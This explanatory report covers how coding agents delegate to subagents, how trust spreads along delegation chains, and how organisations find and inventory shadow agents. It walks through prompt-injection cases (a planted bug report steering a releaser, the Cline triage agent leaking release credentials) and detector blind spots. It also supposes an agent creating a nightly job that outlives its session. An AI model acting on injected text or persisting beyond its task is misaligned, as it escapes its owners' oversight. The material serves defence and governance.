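# Trust propagation and shadow agents when coding agents delegate work

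## How coding agents delegate work

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits code, runs commands and uses tools to complete a software task. The model itself produces only text. A program called the harness builds the model's input, runs the tool calls the model writes, and applies permission rules to them. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI are harnesses, though in everyday use each name refers to both the harness and the model.

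Many of these products now let one agent give part of its job to others. The agent that splits the job is the orchestrator, and an agent that another agent starts to do part of the work is a subagent. A handoff occurs when one agent passes a task to another, or when a result passes back. The handoffs between the user and the agent that finally acts make up a delegation chain. In March 2026, Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about these tools, described the subagent pattern as widely supported.

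For example, a developer might ask an orchestrator to fix a bug that a stranger reported in a public issue. The orchestrator uses three subagents. A researcher reads the issue and searches the web for the cause. A coder edits the files and runs the tests. A releaser holds the credential needed to push the change to the shared repository and deploy it. The developer might not look at anything between the request and the finished release.

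### Why an orchestrator delegates

Coding agents most often delegate to save space in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can work with at once. Everything an agent reads takes up room there. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code recommends a subagent when a side task would fill the main conversation with search results, logs or file contents that nobody will need again. A research subagent can read dozens of pages and return one paragraph to the main agent.

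Specialisation is another reason to delegate. A subagent can have its own instructions, a shorter list of tools and a cheaper model. *Sequential subagents*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, adds independence as a reason, because a reviewer that starts from the changed code, without the builder's explanation of it, has no earlier choice to defend. The slides' rule is to delegate when *p* × *C* > *r*, where *p* is the probability that the second agent finds something the first missed, *C* is the cost of missing it and *r* is the cost of the review. An agent that sees the same material and repeats the same work has a *p* close to zero, so a new context alone does not justify delegating.

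Speed is another reason to delegate. Osmani (2026), in *The Code Agent Orchestra*, the write-up of a conference talk, claims that three parallel agents have three times the throughput of one, but gives no measurement. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) examined 354 recorded executions each of Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code. In 24.3% of the Codex executions, the agent created subagents but never ran any of them at the same time, compared with 1.7% for Claude Code and 2.8% for Kimi Code. The median Claude Code execution had several subagents running at once for more than half of its duration. Parallel work is therefore much more common in some products than in others. Where it is common, a person watching one transcript sees only a fraction of the work.

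### One handoff, step by step

Claude Code is a convenient case because Anthropic documents each stage. Suppose the orchestrator is about to start the researcher.

The main agent begins by writing a task message for the subagent, based on the developer's request. The subagent does not receive the request itself, even when the developer names which subagent to use. UT Austin's slides recommend that the message state an objective, the expected output, the permitted tools and the boundaries, including when to stop. One of their examples asks the subagent to find out why a PDF is outdated, cite the file and line as evidence, make no edits, and stop after 12 minutes. A task message can tell the subagent not to edit, but only the harness can remove the editing tool, which it does based on the subagent's configuration.

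The harness then builds a new context containing the subagent's own system prompt (its standing instructions), the task message, usually the project's instruction files, and a snapshot of the repository's state. It leaves out the conversation and the files the orchestrator has read. The exception is a fork, which inherits the whole conversation. Unless the researcher is a fork, it has no copy of the developer's words to check its task against. Some built-in subagents also start without the project's instruction files, and Anthropic advises restating in the request any rule that must reach them.

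The subagent then acts with whatever authority its tools, credentials and file access give it. Claude Code's built-in search agent can only read. Other subagents can do much more, and the rules for what they inherit vary by product. If a background subagent needs a permission it lacks, the request appears in the developer's main session, labeled with the subagent's name. The orchestrator can also send corrections while the subagent works. The subagent treats these as ordinary direction, but they do not count as the developer's approval of a pending permission request.

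Finally, the researcher sends the orchestrator a summary, under a header that marks it as a subagent's output. The pages it read and the commands it ran stay in its own context. According to UT Austin's slides, source links, qualifiers and open questions are the first things to disappear when one agent summarises another's summary, and the slides recommend that agents pass files to each other instead. The slides are teaching material and give no measured rate of loss, but a report could easily name a faulty parser as the cause of the bug and omit that the stranger was the only source for this. The report would then lack provenance, the record of where a piece of text came from.

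### Four forms of delegation

The handoff just described happens inside one session, under one harness. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of coding agents, found five that support it, through quite different mechanisms. Codex gives the model tools for starting, messaging and closing subagents and lets it decide how to use them. OpenCode assigns each subagent a role, and the harness enforces that role's tool permissions. OpenHands records delegation in the same stream of events as every other action, so it keeps a history of handoffs without extra work.

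Products also differ in who starts the delegation. In Claude Code, the model decides when to delegate. It can also write a program that holds the plan, starts the subagents and keeps their intermediate results out of the main conversation, which Anthropic calls a dynamic workflow. OpenAI's *Subagents*, the documentation page for Codex, states that Codex starts subagents only when the user explicitly asks. That may no longer be true in general, because *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026), an independent guide, reports a newer "proactive" mode in which Codex may start them unprompted.

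Separate sessions can also exchange messages. Claude Code has supported this since August 2026, according to the date on Anthropic's release notes *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026*. An agent in one session can message another of the same user's sessions without being asked. According to Anthropic's documentation, the other session can be on a different machine or in the cloud. Agent teams, an experimental feature that is off by default, go further by having a lead session and several teammates message each other directly. Anthropic warns that once a user turns the feature on, a team can form without anyone asking for one. Unlike a fresh subagent, a session that receives a message already has its own job and whatever permissions the user gave it for that job.

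An orchestrator can also call another vendor's agent. Claude Code's own arrangements use only Claude sessions as workers, and Anthropic instructs users to connect any other agent as an MCP server, a program that offers tools to a model through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. The calling harness then sends a request and receives a result, as with any other tool. The other vendor's harness controls the steps in between, including any further handoffs, and an auditor will not find them in the first system's logs.

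The remaining form is an agent that starts in a build pipeline or in the cloud. Osmani describes how a developer can assign a GitHub issue to Copilot's coding agent, which works inside GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, and produces a draft pull request (a proposed change for others to review). A Slack message or Jira ticket can also trigger it. Google's Jules and the web version of Codex run similarly on cloud machines. UT Austin's slides show one-line commands that run an agent from a shell script or a scheduler. One such command is enough to create a shadow agent, which uses an organisation's access but which the people responsible do not know about or have not approved.

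These agents can run unattended. According to OpenAI, if an action in Codex needs new approval and no one is available to give it, the action fails and the error goes back to the parent. People who want unattended jobs to finish therefore have an incentive to grant permissions in advance, and to grant more than the job needs.

These forms combine. In the example, the orchestrator might run the researcher as a subagent, ask another vendor's agent for a second opinion, and leave the release to a pipeline that starts when the coder's change arrives.

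### How many agents, and how deep

By default, subagents in Claude Code can start other subagents down to three layers below the main conversation, and 20 can run at once. Anthropic doesn't limit the total per session. Workflow scripts have separate limits of 16 agents at once, which users can raise to 256, and 1,000 per run, with a warning when a run schedules more than 25. OpenAI's Codex has much lower default limits of six open agent threads and one layer of nesting. OpenAI says it limits nesting because deeper nesting can turn a broad instruction into repeated rounds of new agents, with costs that are hard to predict.

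Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* advertises "tens to hundreds of parallel subagents in a single session". A workflow can use hundreds of subagents, but by default no more than 16 run at once.

Measured use of subagents is mostly smaller. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, includes questions about large codebases, which suit delegation well. Claude Opus 4.6 used at least one subagent in 96.5% of trials and averaged 2.64 per trial; Sonnet 4.6 used at least one in 98.9% and averaged 1.21. Gemini 3.1 Pro delegated in 1.1% of trials and Gemini 3 Flash in 0.3%, although their harness also offered delegation. The Claude models ran in Claude Code and the Gemini models in Gemini CLI, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the model from that of the harness. All four models now have successors.

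Coding agents start more subagents on larger jobs. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on building whole repositories in Claude Code. With a smaller model as the default for subagents, the main agent started 32 subagents on one project and 14 on another. Each count comes from a single run, so it indicates little more than an order of magnitude.

Teams usually define only a few subagents in advance. *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) counted 450 subagent definitions in 131 repositories, with a median of two per repository and a maximum of 17. Each definition describes a kind of subagent, and an orchestrator can start the same kind many times. It can also use built-in subagents that have no file in the repository.

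Depth is a poor guide to how far text can travel. The researcher, the coder and the releaser all sit one layer below the orchestrator, so the example would fit within Codex's default of a single layer. Yet text the stranger wrote can reach the releaser through four handoffs, from the researcher to the orchestrator, then to the coder, back to the orchestrator, and finally to the releaser. Messages between sessions make the chain longer. Claude Code counts layers from each session's main conversation, so a session that receives a message can start three layers of its own.

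### Authority and belief

Prompt injection means planting instructions in content that an agent will read, to redirect it from the user's task. It works because the user's request, the project's rules and the text of a web page all reach the model as text in one context, and models do not reliably distinguish text they should obey from text they should only read. The stranger in the example could put instructions in the bug report for whichever agent opens it.

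The damage usually depends on an older problem called the confused deputy, in which a program has more authority than its caller and the caller causes it to misuse that authority. In a case Norm Hardy described in 1988, a compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held the computer's billing file. A user who had no permission to change the billing file named it as the destination for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it.

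The releaser is a deputy in Hardy's sense. The stranger cannot push code to the repository, so they aim to have the releaser use its access to do it. Agents are easier to confuse than the compiler was, because almost any text in an agent's context can influence what it does next. The compiler went wrong through one input that expected a file name.

Trust propagation, the spread of trust along a delegation chain, consists of two separate processes. Authority spreads when an agent starts another with tools, credentials or file access. An auditor can in principle list all of this authority from configuration and logs. Belief, which no permission file records, spreads when an agent acts on what a message says as if it were true or the user had asked for it.

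A message from one Claude Code session to another brings no authority with it. As Anthropic describes the rules, the message cannot answer a permission prompt, commands in its text do not run, and anything the receiving agent does in response must pass the receiving session's own permission checks. The receiving agent can still take the message's contents as fact and act on them with the permissions it already has. The header on a subagent's report has the same limit. It states that instructions and claims of approval in the report carry no authority from the user, but this doesn't cover a false statement about what causes a bug, because such a statement claims no authority.

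Suppose the orchestrator gives the researcher all of the developer's permissions, including the right to deploy. An instruction hidden in the issue then has to mislead only one agent. Or suppose that each agent has exactly the access it needs, but the stranger writes that a certain replacement package fixes the bug. The researcher reports this as a finding. The orchestrator writes it into the coder's task as a requirement, the coder installs the package, the tests pass, and the releaser deploys the result. A policy check is ordinary code outside the model that decides whether an action may run. It would approve every step here if it looked only at each agent's permissions.

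## Finding shadow agents

An auditor must know that an agent exists before checking what it is allowed to do. In the example, finding the researcher, the coder and the releaser is easy because one harness starts all three. Finding an agent is much harder when an employee has set it up privately, when it is left over from a finished project but still holds a working credential, or when a software package has installed it without anyone asking. Security writers use "shadow agent" loosely for more than one of these situations, and an organisation that looks for only one will miss the others.

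### What the term covers

A shadow agent is most commonly an agent that staff deploy without approval. Google Cloud's *Cybersecurity Forecast 2026*, announced in *Preparing for Threats to Come* (Greenberg, November 2025), predicted that employees would deploy autonomous agents for work "regardless of corporate approval" and so open routes for sensitive data that nobody controls. The term comes from "shadow AI", which in turn comes from "shadow IT", an older name for software that an IT department never approved. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*, which covers a warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), defines shadow AI as any AI technology outside an organisation's approved systems and processes. A chatbot in a browser tab can be shadow AI, but it is a shadow agent only if it can also act through tools, credentials or file access.

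tianpan.co's *Shadow Agents* (2026), a post on a personal blog, applies the term to something easier to overlook. An engineer adds model calls, with access to real data and the ability to take real actions, to an internal service that the company approved for another purpose. The company knows the engineer and the service. Only the agent inside the service has escaped review. The post blames a gap in definitions for this and not careless engineers, who are reusing existing infrastructure and shipping quickly, as their employer asked.

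An approved agent can also lose its supervision later. The project ends, the agent's owner changes jobs, and the agent's token still works. Security staff call this a standing privilege, a permission that stays on whether or not a current task needs it. *Shadow Agents, Standing Privileges, and the Governance Gap Between Deployment and Discovery* (Badlani and Bansal, 2026), an O'Reilly article, links standing privileges to shadow agents. It cites a January 2026 survey of 500 US security practitioners by CyberArk, which sells access management. Only 1% had fully implemented just-in-time privileged access, which grants a permission when a task needs it and then withdraws it. 91% said at least half of all privileged access was always on. The survey asked about privileged access in general, so it shows how easily an agent could keep its access after its purpose has ended but does not count agents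 that have done so.

Many organisations keep standing access deliberately. Help Net Security's *The hidden risk of non-human identities in AI adoption* (2026) reports a survey by Delinea, another access-management vendor, in which 74% of organisations said that agents and other automated accounts need standing access to meet uptime expectations, and 59% said they had no workable alternative. Ordinary company routines do not end that access either. The Hacker News' *AI Agents* (2026) points out that agents do not leave through HR or retire their accounts when projects end. Calling a once-approved agent a shadow agent stretches the term, because somebody approved it. This seems reasonable when the approved purpose or period has ended, since nobody responsible then knows what the agent is doing with its access.

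That leaves agents that no person assessed, because another agent started them or a package installed them. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) comes closest to describing these. It uses "second-order" shadow IT for the scripts, automations, packages and MCP servers that an agent leaves behind, and notes that some of these themselves call a model and act. Using "shadow agent" for them, and for an agent that arrives inside a package, extends the term again.

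In all of these cases, the test is whether a person responsible for the system has assessed the agent for its current access and purpose, and whether that assessment is still valid.

### Why an ordinary subagent is not a shadow agent

The researcher in the example is not a shadow agent by that test, even though the developer never approved it by name. The organisation approved the harness, including its way of starting subagents. A configuration file sets the researcher's tools, and the session's records show that it ran and which agent started it. This holds even though it ran for two minutes alongside thirty others.

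An agent can become a shadow agent when it operates outside the arrangement that somebody approved. Suppose a coding agent, while fixing an unreliable test, writes a scheduled job that runs a second agent every night with the developer's token. The job continues after the session ends, and nothing in its later runs refers back to the developer's request. Or suppose the coding agent calls another vendor's agent, which starts helpers under a harness that the organisation has never assessed. Missing records can have the same effect. If a company approved subagents on the condition that it could trace them, and someone turns off the logging, the people responsible no longer know which subagents are running.

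An approved subagent with too much authority may be just as dangerous as a shadow agent, but it is a different problem because the people responsible know where to find it.

### The Cline release of February 2026

Cline is an open-source coding agent. OpenClaw is a separate open-source agent that can run commands and read and write files with its user's permissions. On 17 February 2026 an unauthorised party published version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program to npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. According to Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the program itself was identical to the previous release. The package had a new version number and an added instruction that installed OpenClaw on the same machine, though the user hadn't asked for it.

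Cline published a corrected version and revoked the credential about eight hours later. StepSecurity's monitoring system flagged the release within 15 minutes, and Likhith (2026), writing for the company, puts the number of downloads at about 4,000. The number of affected people is probably lower, because automated builds also download packages and one machine can download the same package many times. The release was available for about eight hours, but OpenClaw could stay on a machine for longer. Rizwan gives separate commands for updating Cline and removing OpenClaw, so a developer who only updated would still have OpenClaw.

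Most sources describe the harm as minor. Rizwan describes OpenClaw as a legitimate project that poses no security risk, GitLab's copy of the security advisory, *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), also calls it non-malicious, and Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack Targeting Cline Installs OpenClaw*, rates the overall impact as low. But "no security risk" is too strong. According to TechRadar's opinion article *Shadow AI and agents like OpenClaw are hijacking corporate data too easily*, Cisco's researchers tested the top-ranked community extension for OpenClaw and found that it silently sent data to an attacker's server. People who don't know they have OpenClaw won't check its extensions or install its updates. However, Rizwan reports only that the package installed OpenClaw. A program that nobody has started doesn't act with anybody's access, so strictly, OpenClaw became a shadow agent only on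 machines where something later ran it.

The credential used for the release was exposed through an agent that Cline had put into a GitHub pipeline in December 2025 to sort incoming issues, which any GitHub user could write. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported on 1 January that an attacker could use text in an issue to reach Cline's release credentials through that agent. Cline did not act on the report until Khan published it on 9 February, and then removed the agent within 30 minutes. While replacing its credentials, however, Cline deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one working. That token remained a standing privilege for eight more days, although Cline believed it had been revoked. Its staff had checked npm's management page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens.

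### Detecting agents on company computers

Canale and Soulis built a program, Agent Detector, to find agents on Windows computers, and tested it under controlled conditions. They count software as an agent if it reaches a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools that carry those actions out. Their taxonomy has nine classes:

- command-line coding agents
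- desktop agents
- code editors built around AI
- agents and assistants that run inside other editors
- programs that run models locally
- browsers and browser extensions with agents
- frameworks for building agents
- home-made agents
- supporting infrastructure, such as MCP servers

The classes overlap. Claude Code is a command-line agent, but it can run inside an editor and start MCP servers. What matters more for detection is how far an agent resembles a finished product, because products leave many more traces. Canale and Soulis compared Claude Code on a real workstation with a short Python script that imitates an agent:

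| Kind of trace | Claude Code | Home-made Python agent |
|---|---|---|
| Software identity | Program recognisable from its install path | None; Windows shows only Python |
| Running process | Starts command shells | Starts a command shell |
| Network | Connection to Anthropic's address range | Connection to Anthropic's address range |
| Installation | Editor extension, npm package, launcher script | None |
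| Configuration | Folders in the user's profile | None |
| History | Recent activity in its project folder | None |

A list of installed software would therefore miss the home-made agent. Detecting agents by their behaviour is also difficult, because package installers and code editors, like agents, hold connections to remote services and run commands. Canale and Soulis describe a running program *p* by its behaviour β(*p*), such as its child processes and the timing of its connections, and its identity ι(*p*), the names of the software and of the services it contacts. Two programs *a* and *b* are behavioural twins when β(*a*) = β(*b*) but ι(*a*) ≠ ι(*b*). Any detector *f* that uses only behaviour must give *f*(*a*) = *f*(*b*), so if *a* is an agent and *b* is not, it either misses *a* or raises a false alarm about *b*. This is true by definition, but real agents and scripts are rarely exact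 twins, and Canale and Soulis concede that a detector with finer data on timing and traffic volume might separate them.

Agent Detector combines both kinds of evidence. Its main rule for agents without a product name matches any process that is connected to a known model service and has a command shell among its child or grandchild processes. Its catalogue lists 39 tools and has 184 entries for model services. Recognising the service is the difficult part, because Windows records a connection's numerical address, which many unrelated sites can share. The detector looks for the matching name in the DNS cache, the computer's temporary record of names it has recently looked up, or recognises an address range that a provider reserves for its models. It never reads prompts or file contents. When it finds an unapproved agent, it shows the user a notice that they must acknowledge, but it does not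 block anything.

To evaluate the detector, Canale and Soulis ran 12 synthetic agents, three AI components that are not agents by themselves, and nine harmless programs on one laptop. Most of the synthetic agents contacted a real model service with an invalid key and sent harmless commands to a shell. Three of the harmless programs ran the same scripts as synthetic agents but contacted a different kind of service, such as a package index. The other six did ordinary development work, such as installing packages and building code. The detector scanned each program three times within about half a minute of its start. They ran the whole test five times with standard-user rights and five times with administrator rights.

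With standard rights, Agent Detector found all 12 agents in a majority of runs, though it found two of them in only three runs out of five. It flagged none of the nine harmless programs. With administrator rights it found 11 of the 12 agents, again with no false alarms. A behavioural rule that looked for a script interpreter with a secure web connection and a shell found nine agents but also flagged four harmless programs, including every twin. A broader version of the rule found ten agents and also flagged four harmless programs. Matching the names of known programs found no agents, because the agents had no product names.

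These results show that the simple behavioural rules fail on twins, but they are weak evidence of how Agent Detector would perform across a company. The exact 95% interval is 74% to 100% for its detection rate and 0% to about 34% for its false alarm rate, the latter based on zero false alarms in nine programs. Canale and Soulis had also corrected the detector after earlier versions made mistakes on five of the test programs, so those five no longer test how it handles unfamiliar cases. Every scan also came seconds after the agent started, while in normal use the detector scans once an hour.

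Whether a scan finds an agent depends heavily on when it runs. One synthetic agent closed its connection between calls, as many real ones do. Canale and Soulis scanned it 40 times at random moments, and the detector reported it 15 times (38%). In another experiment, agents held a single connection open to providers that share addresses with other sites. After at most 295 seconds, the detector could no longer identify what any of them was connected to, although all the connections were still open. An hourly scan would usually miss such an agent.

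The detector also missed an agent that ran for five seconds between scans, one that reached its model through an unlisted intermediary, and one in a Linux virtual machine on the same laptop. It does not cover agents that run entirely in the cloud, and Canale and Soulis do not claim that it would catch an administrator who deliberately hides an agent. OpenClaw appeared after they had designed the catalogue, so the detector's general rules could find it only while it was active. The detector would probably have missed a copy that the Cline release had installed but nobody had started.

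The detector also reports one finding per tool and user, so a Claude Code session with ten subagents would produce the same output as one with none. An organisation can use the detector to find out that a harness is present on a laptop, but it needs the harness's own records to trace the rest of the delegation chain.

### Taking an inventory

Most organisations have no current list of their agents to compare such findings with. In a survey that the identity company Strata commissioned from the Cloud Security Alliance, 21% of organisations kept a real-time registry, and another 32% had records that were not real-time. Guesses are often too low to substitute for a list. SecureWorld's *Shadow AI's Next Act* cites research by ThreatDown, a security vendor, in which 74% of organisations were running more AI tools than they expected. Of those that predicted five or fewer, 30% had at least 16.

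An inventory has to draw on several places, because each reveals agents that the others miss.

A good place to start looking for shadow agents is the processes running on laptops and servers. A scanner like Agent Detector needs high system privileges to inspect other users' processes, and its report should list what it could not read, so that readers don't take an empty result to mean there are no agents. Continuous logging of process starts and name lookups can catch short-lived agents that an hourly scan misses, though it produces much more data.

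A security team can also find agents through the credentials they use. The team lists the tokens, keys and service accounts that can change code, publish a release or reach production data, then checks which program last used each one. This can expose a cloud agent that a laptop scan would miss. The Hacker News warns that agents tend to use whatever access already works, including stale service accounts and long-lived tokens, so a dormant account that becomes active again deserves attention. Cline's mistake shows that a management page is not enough to confirm that a credential has been revoked, and Cline now tests whether revoked credentials still work.

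Configuration files reveal agents that are not running. An inventory should cover the agent settings and lists of MCP servers in users' profiles, and those in repositories too, because many tools read settings from the project folder. The version of Agent Detector that Canale and Soulis evaluated reads MCP lists only from the profile. The inventory should record that a key exists but not its value, or it will become a store of secrets.

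Pipelines need a separate search. It should cover build workflows, schedulers and cloud accounts for commands that start an agent, and the code of approved services for the model calls that tianpan.co describes. It should also record who can trigger each agent and whose text the agent reads. Cline's issue-sorting agent would have stood out because anyone with a GitHub account could give it work.

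Network logs are a useful cross-check because they can show connections to model services from machines that no scanner covers, but they don't show which process made the connection. They also miss local models and any laptop that is off the company network and not using a company proxy.

The next step is to merge the findings so that a process, a token and a configuration file belonging to the same agent become one entry. Each entry needs at least five fields, which the table shows for the releaser from the example and for a copy of OpenClaw found on a laptop after the Cline release.

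| Field | What to record | The releaser | OpenClaw on a laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | A named person who answers for the agent | The developer who runs the orchestrator | The laptop's user, until someone else takes responsibility |
| Parent | The person, agent or package that started or installed it | The orchestrator | Cline 2.3.0 |
| Purpose | The task that justifies its access | Push and deploy the bug fix | None |
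| Authority | Everything it can reach through tools, credentials and files | The shared repository and the deployment system | Everything the user's account can reach, once it runs |
| Expiry | The date or event that ends its access | The end of the release | Now |

*Shadow IT Was Hard to Govern. Shadow AI Is Harder*, a blog post by the vendor JumpCloud, says that the owner must be one verified person, not a team alias or shared inbox, and that an agent and its subagents must be retired when that person leaves. The parent field connects an entry to its delegation chain. Without it, an auditor who finds the nightly job in the earlier example would see the developer's token and might conclude that the developer had set up the job.

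Under authority, the entry should list what the agent can reach rather than what its owner normally does. ITPro's *How can IT leaders tackle shadow agentic AI threats?* cites a report in which Cyera, a data-security vendor, says that people never use 96% of enterprise permissions. An agent that inherits those permissions can use all of them.

Expiry matters most for preventing standing privileges, because access ends unless the owner renews it. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* explains that unapproved agents in particular need an expiry date because an organisation is unlikely to formally retire an agent it never formally adopted.

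A subagent that exists for ninety seconds does not need its own entry. It is enough to record its definition, with the orchestrator as parent and the widest authority the definition allows. Individual runs can stay in the logs. Experiments need a threshold for formal review, which DataRobot, a company that sells agent software, recommends defining in advance in *Shadow agents*. Access to a production credential would be a sensible threshold.

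Scanning employees' computers is also a form of monitoring, because an hourly record of active tools shows when each person works with an agent. Canale and Soulis advise organisations under European data protection law to assume they need an impact assessment, and point out that French employers with at least fifty staff must consult the works council first. They also recommend a silent trial on a small group, before any employee sees a notice, to find out how many false alarms the detector produces.

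How often to repeat the inventory depends on how quickly new agents appear. Canale and Soulis offer a simple model. Let *X*<sub>t</sub> be the number of unapproved scripts, tools and agents in month *t*, and *A*<sub>t</sub> the number of employees who use an unapproved agent. Then

*X*<sub>t+1</sub> = (1 − δ + σφ) *X*<sub>t</sub> + ρ*A*<sub>t</sub>

where δ is the share that disappears each month, ρ is the number of items each such employee creates through an agent, φ is the share of existing items that are agents themselves, and σ is the number of new items each of those creates. If σφ is greater than δ, the total grows exponentially even if no more employees join in. In their illustration, raising δ from 0.05 to 0.15 stops the exponential growth, but the total still settles at ten items per employee, ten times the level without agents. The numbers are invented for the purpose, and Canale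 and Soulis know of no measurement of σ, so the model cannot say whether any real organisation is near the threshold. It does identify a number worth tracking from one inventory to the next, which is how many of the new entries have an agent as their parent.

### Whether to ban unapproved agents

Google Cloud argues against forbidding unapproved agents, saying that a ban drives use off the company network, where nobody can see it. Its alternative is to route and monitor all agent traffic, a job for the kind of security products it sells. But the NCSC, which sells nothing, takes a similar view. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the agency's chief technology officer for architecture told organisations they cannot hope to block every AI tool. The agency recommends reducing shadow AI instead of trying to eliminate it. ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'* quotes the agency's explanation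 that staff will continue to adopt unassessed services where security policies fail to meet business needs.

People state the objection more confidently than the survey evidence warrants. TechRadar's article cites a figure from Software AG, a software vendor, that 46% of employees would continue to use unapproved AI tools after an explicit ban. This figure measures stated intentions about AI tools in general. The other 54% did not say they would continue, so a ban might reduce use considerably while hiding what remains. *How C-suite leaders are taming shadow AI* (Prince, 2026), an article on the site of the identity vendor Okta, cites a 2025 Gartner survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI services. That is evidence that some employees ignore bans, but not that bans increase hidden use. Neither survey compares the same organisation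 before and after a ban, and neither covers agents specifically.

Employees often conceal their use of AI even where nobody mentions a ban. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 study of 48,000 people in which 61% had avoided revealing that they used AI at work. They argue for informing people instead of blocking them, partly because some employees use agents in good faith, do not hide them and often do not know that a policy exists. They have not yet tried their notice on a real workforce, so it is unknown whether it changes what people do. Employees may learn to click away a notice that returns every hour.

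The objection also depends on where the agent runs. An employee whose company blocks a writing assistant can use it on a personal phone. An agent in a release pipeline can't be moved this way, because it is useful only with the company's credential, and the company decides which programs receive it. A strict rule for pipelines and production credentials will therefore lead to little hidden use, provided that the approved route is quick enough for people to take it. On laptops, where employees have alternatives, an organisation will probably learn more by offering approved agents and asking people to register the others they use.

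## Mapping which permissions each agent holds

An agent's configuration file is only a starting point for filling in the authority field of its inventory entry. A subagent may inherit permissions that are not listed in its file. A choice the developer made earlier in the session may override the file. An agent that lacks a permission may also get another agent that has it to perform the action. An auditor therefore needs to know the product's inheritance rules and which agents act on whose messages.

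### What a subagent inherits

Coding agents follow no common rule for setting a subagent's permissions. Claude Code starts from the parent's permissions. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* (July 2026 version) describes built-in subagents as inheriting them "with additional tool restrictions". Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, starts from the child's own configuration. ZeroClaw, a general agent runtime, does either, depending on which tool the parent uses. ZeroClaw Labs' *Delegation & SubAgents* describes one tool that starts a copy of the parent and another that, if policy allows, hands the task to a separately configured agent. Codex passes on the parent's sandbox but lets the child's configuration file change some settings.

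The table compares the defaults. A saved approval is a permission that the user grants once and the harness applies again later.

| Product and date of documentation | Sandbox and permission settings | Saved approvals | Credentials | Depth and number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: Anthropic, November 2026 | Child keeps the session's permission rules and often its permission mode; its file can remove tools | A lasting approval for a background child applies to the whole session | MCP servers that the child's file names share the parent's connection | 3 layers; 20 at once; no limit on the total |
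| Codex: OpenAI, June 2026 | Child inherits the parent's sandbox; its file can set another, but live choices in the parent's session override the file | Live approval choices pass to each new child | Child inherits MCP servers unless its file sets its own | 1 layer; 6 open threads |
| Kiro CLI: Kiro, May 2026 | Tools and tool settings come from the child's configuration | Child's configuration sets them; the parent's can list agents that run without prompts | Default child can use the AWS tool and all MCP tools set up for the user or workspace | 4 at once; no depth limit given |
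| ZeroClaw, copy of the parent: ZeroClaw Labs, June 2026 | Parent's security policy, unchanged | Parent's approval rules | Parent's secret store | 1 layer; copies share the parent's action and cost budgets |
| ZeroClaw, handoff to another agent: ZeroClaw Labs, June 2026 | Target's own policy, within a risk profile that both agents share | Target's approval rules | Target's own identity | 3 layers |
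| GitHub Copilot | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Cursor | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

Willison's March 2026 list shows that Cursor and Visual Studio Code, where many developers use Copilot, both document subagents. An organisation that uses either tool should fill in that tool's row from the vendor's current documentation rather than assume it works like one of the other tools.

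### Where the configuration file misleads

In Claude Code, the permission mode sets how often the harness asks the developer for approval. A subagent's definition can specify a mode, but Anthropic says Claude Code ignores it when the main conversation skips permission prompts, accepts edits automatically or leaves decisions to a classifier. In those cases, the subagent uses the main conversation's mode. In the default mode, the subagent's definition usually applies, though it cannot make the subagent skip all prompts. An auditor therefore needs to check both the definition and the session's mode, because a subagent with a cautious definition may edit files without asking if the session allows it, and a subagent in a cautious session may have its own setting that accepts edits.

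An agent's tool list can also understate its permissions. Anthropic's example code reviewer has no editing tools, but it can still change files by running shell commands. Turning on persistent memory for a subagent also gives it tools to write and edit files. Claude Code silently ignores field names it does not recognise, so a restriction with a misspelt field name has no effect.

When several definitions share a name, Claude Code loads the one from the location with the highest priority. The organisation's managed settings come first, followed by the command line, the project folder, the user's folder and plugins. A project definition called Explore replaces the built-in search agent of that name, so an auditor cannot tell from the name whether the agent is read-only.

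Codex relies more on its sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Codex* documentation, the operating system enforces the sandbox, which typically confines the agent to the current workspace, and network access is off by default. A separate approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask. A subagent's file can specify a read-only sandbox, but when Codex starts the subagent, it reapplies any choices the developer made during the parent's session. A developer who removes the restrictions for one job may therefore also remove them for a supposedly read-only subagent.

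One of OpenAI's example agents, a browser debugger, is instructed not to edit application code, but its sandbox lets it write to the workspace. An auditor should record that this agent has write access, because the instruction does not remove that access.

Vaughan (2026) reports in *Rollout Token Budgets and Multi-Agent Delegation* that Codex's default mode adds an instruction to the model's context not to start subagents unless the user asks. The mode called "none" omits this instruction and leaves the delegation tools accessible. The agent can start subagents in both modes. In the "proactive" mode, Codex may delegate unprompted, but Vaughan reports that the limits on depth and number still apply and that every child still gets the parent's sandbox policy.

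In Kiro, the child's file is a better record of what the child can do, but the parent's file shows little of what can happen on the parent's behalf. Kiro's documentation describes an example orchestrator with two tools, one for reading files and one for starting subagents. The default subagent has the same built-in tools as the default main agent, including file writing, a shell and access to Amazon's cloud. Two settings limit the orchestrator's use of subagents. One lists the agents it may start, and the other lists those that run without asking the user. Both accept patterns such as `docs-*`, so a new agent with a matching name becomes available without anyone editing the orchestrator's file.

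In ZeroClaw, a copy of an agent gets every permission its parent has. The software can check a narrower policy for a copy and reject any policy that adds a privilege, but according to ZeroClaw Labs, nothing in the current release supplies a narrower policy. Copies share their parent's budgets, so a parent cannot exceed its hourly limit on actions by starting more copies.

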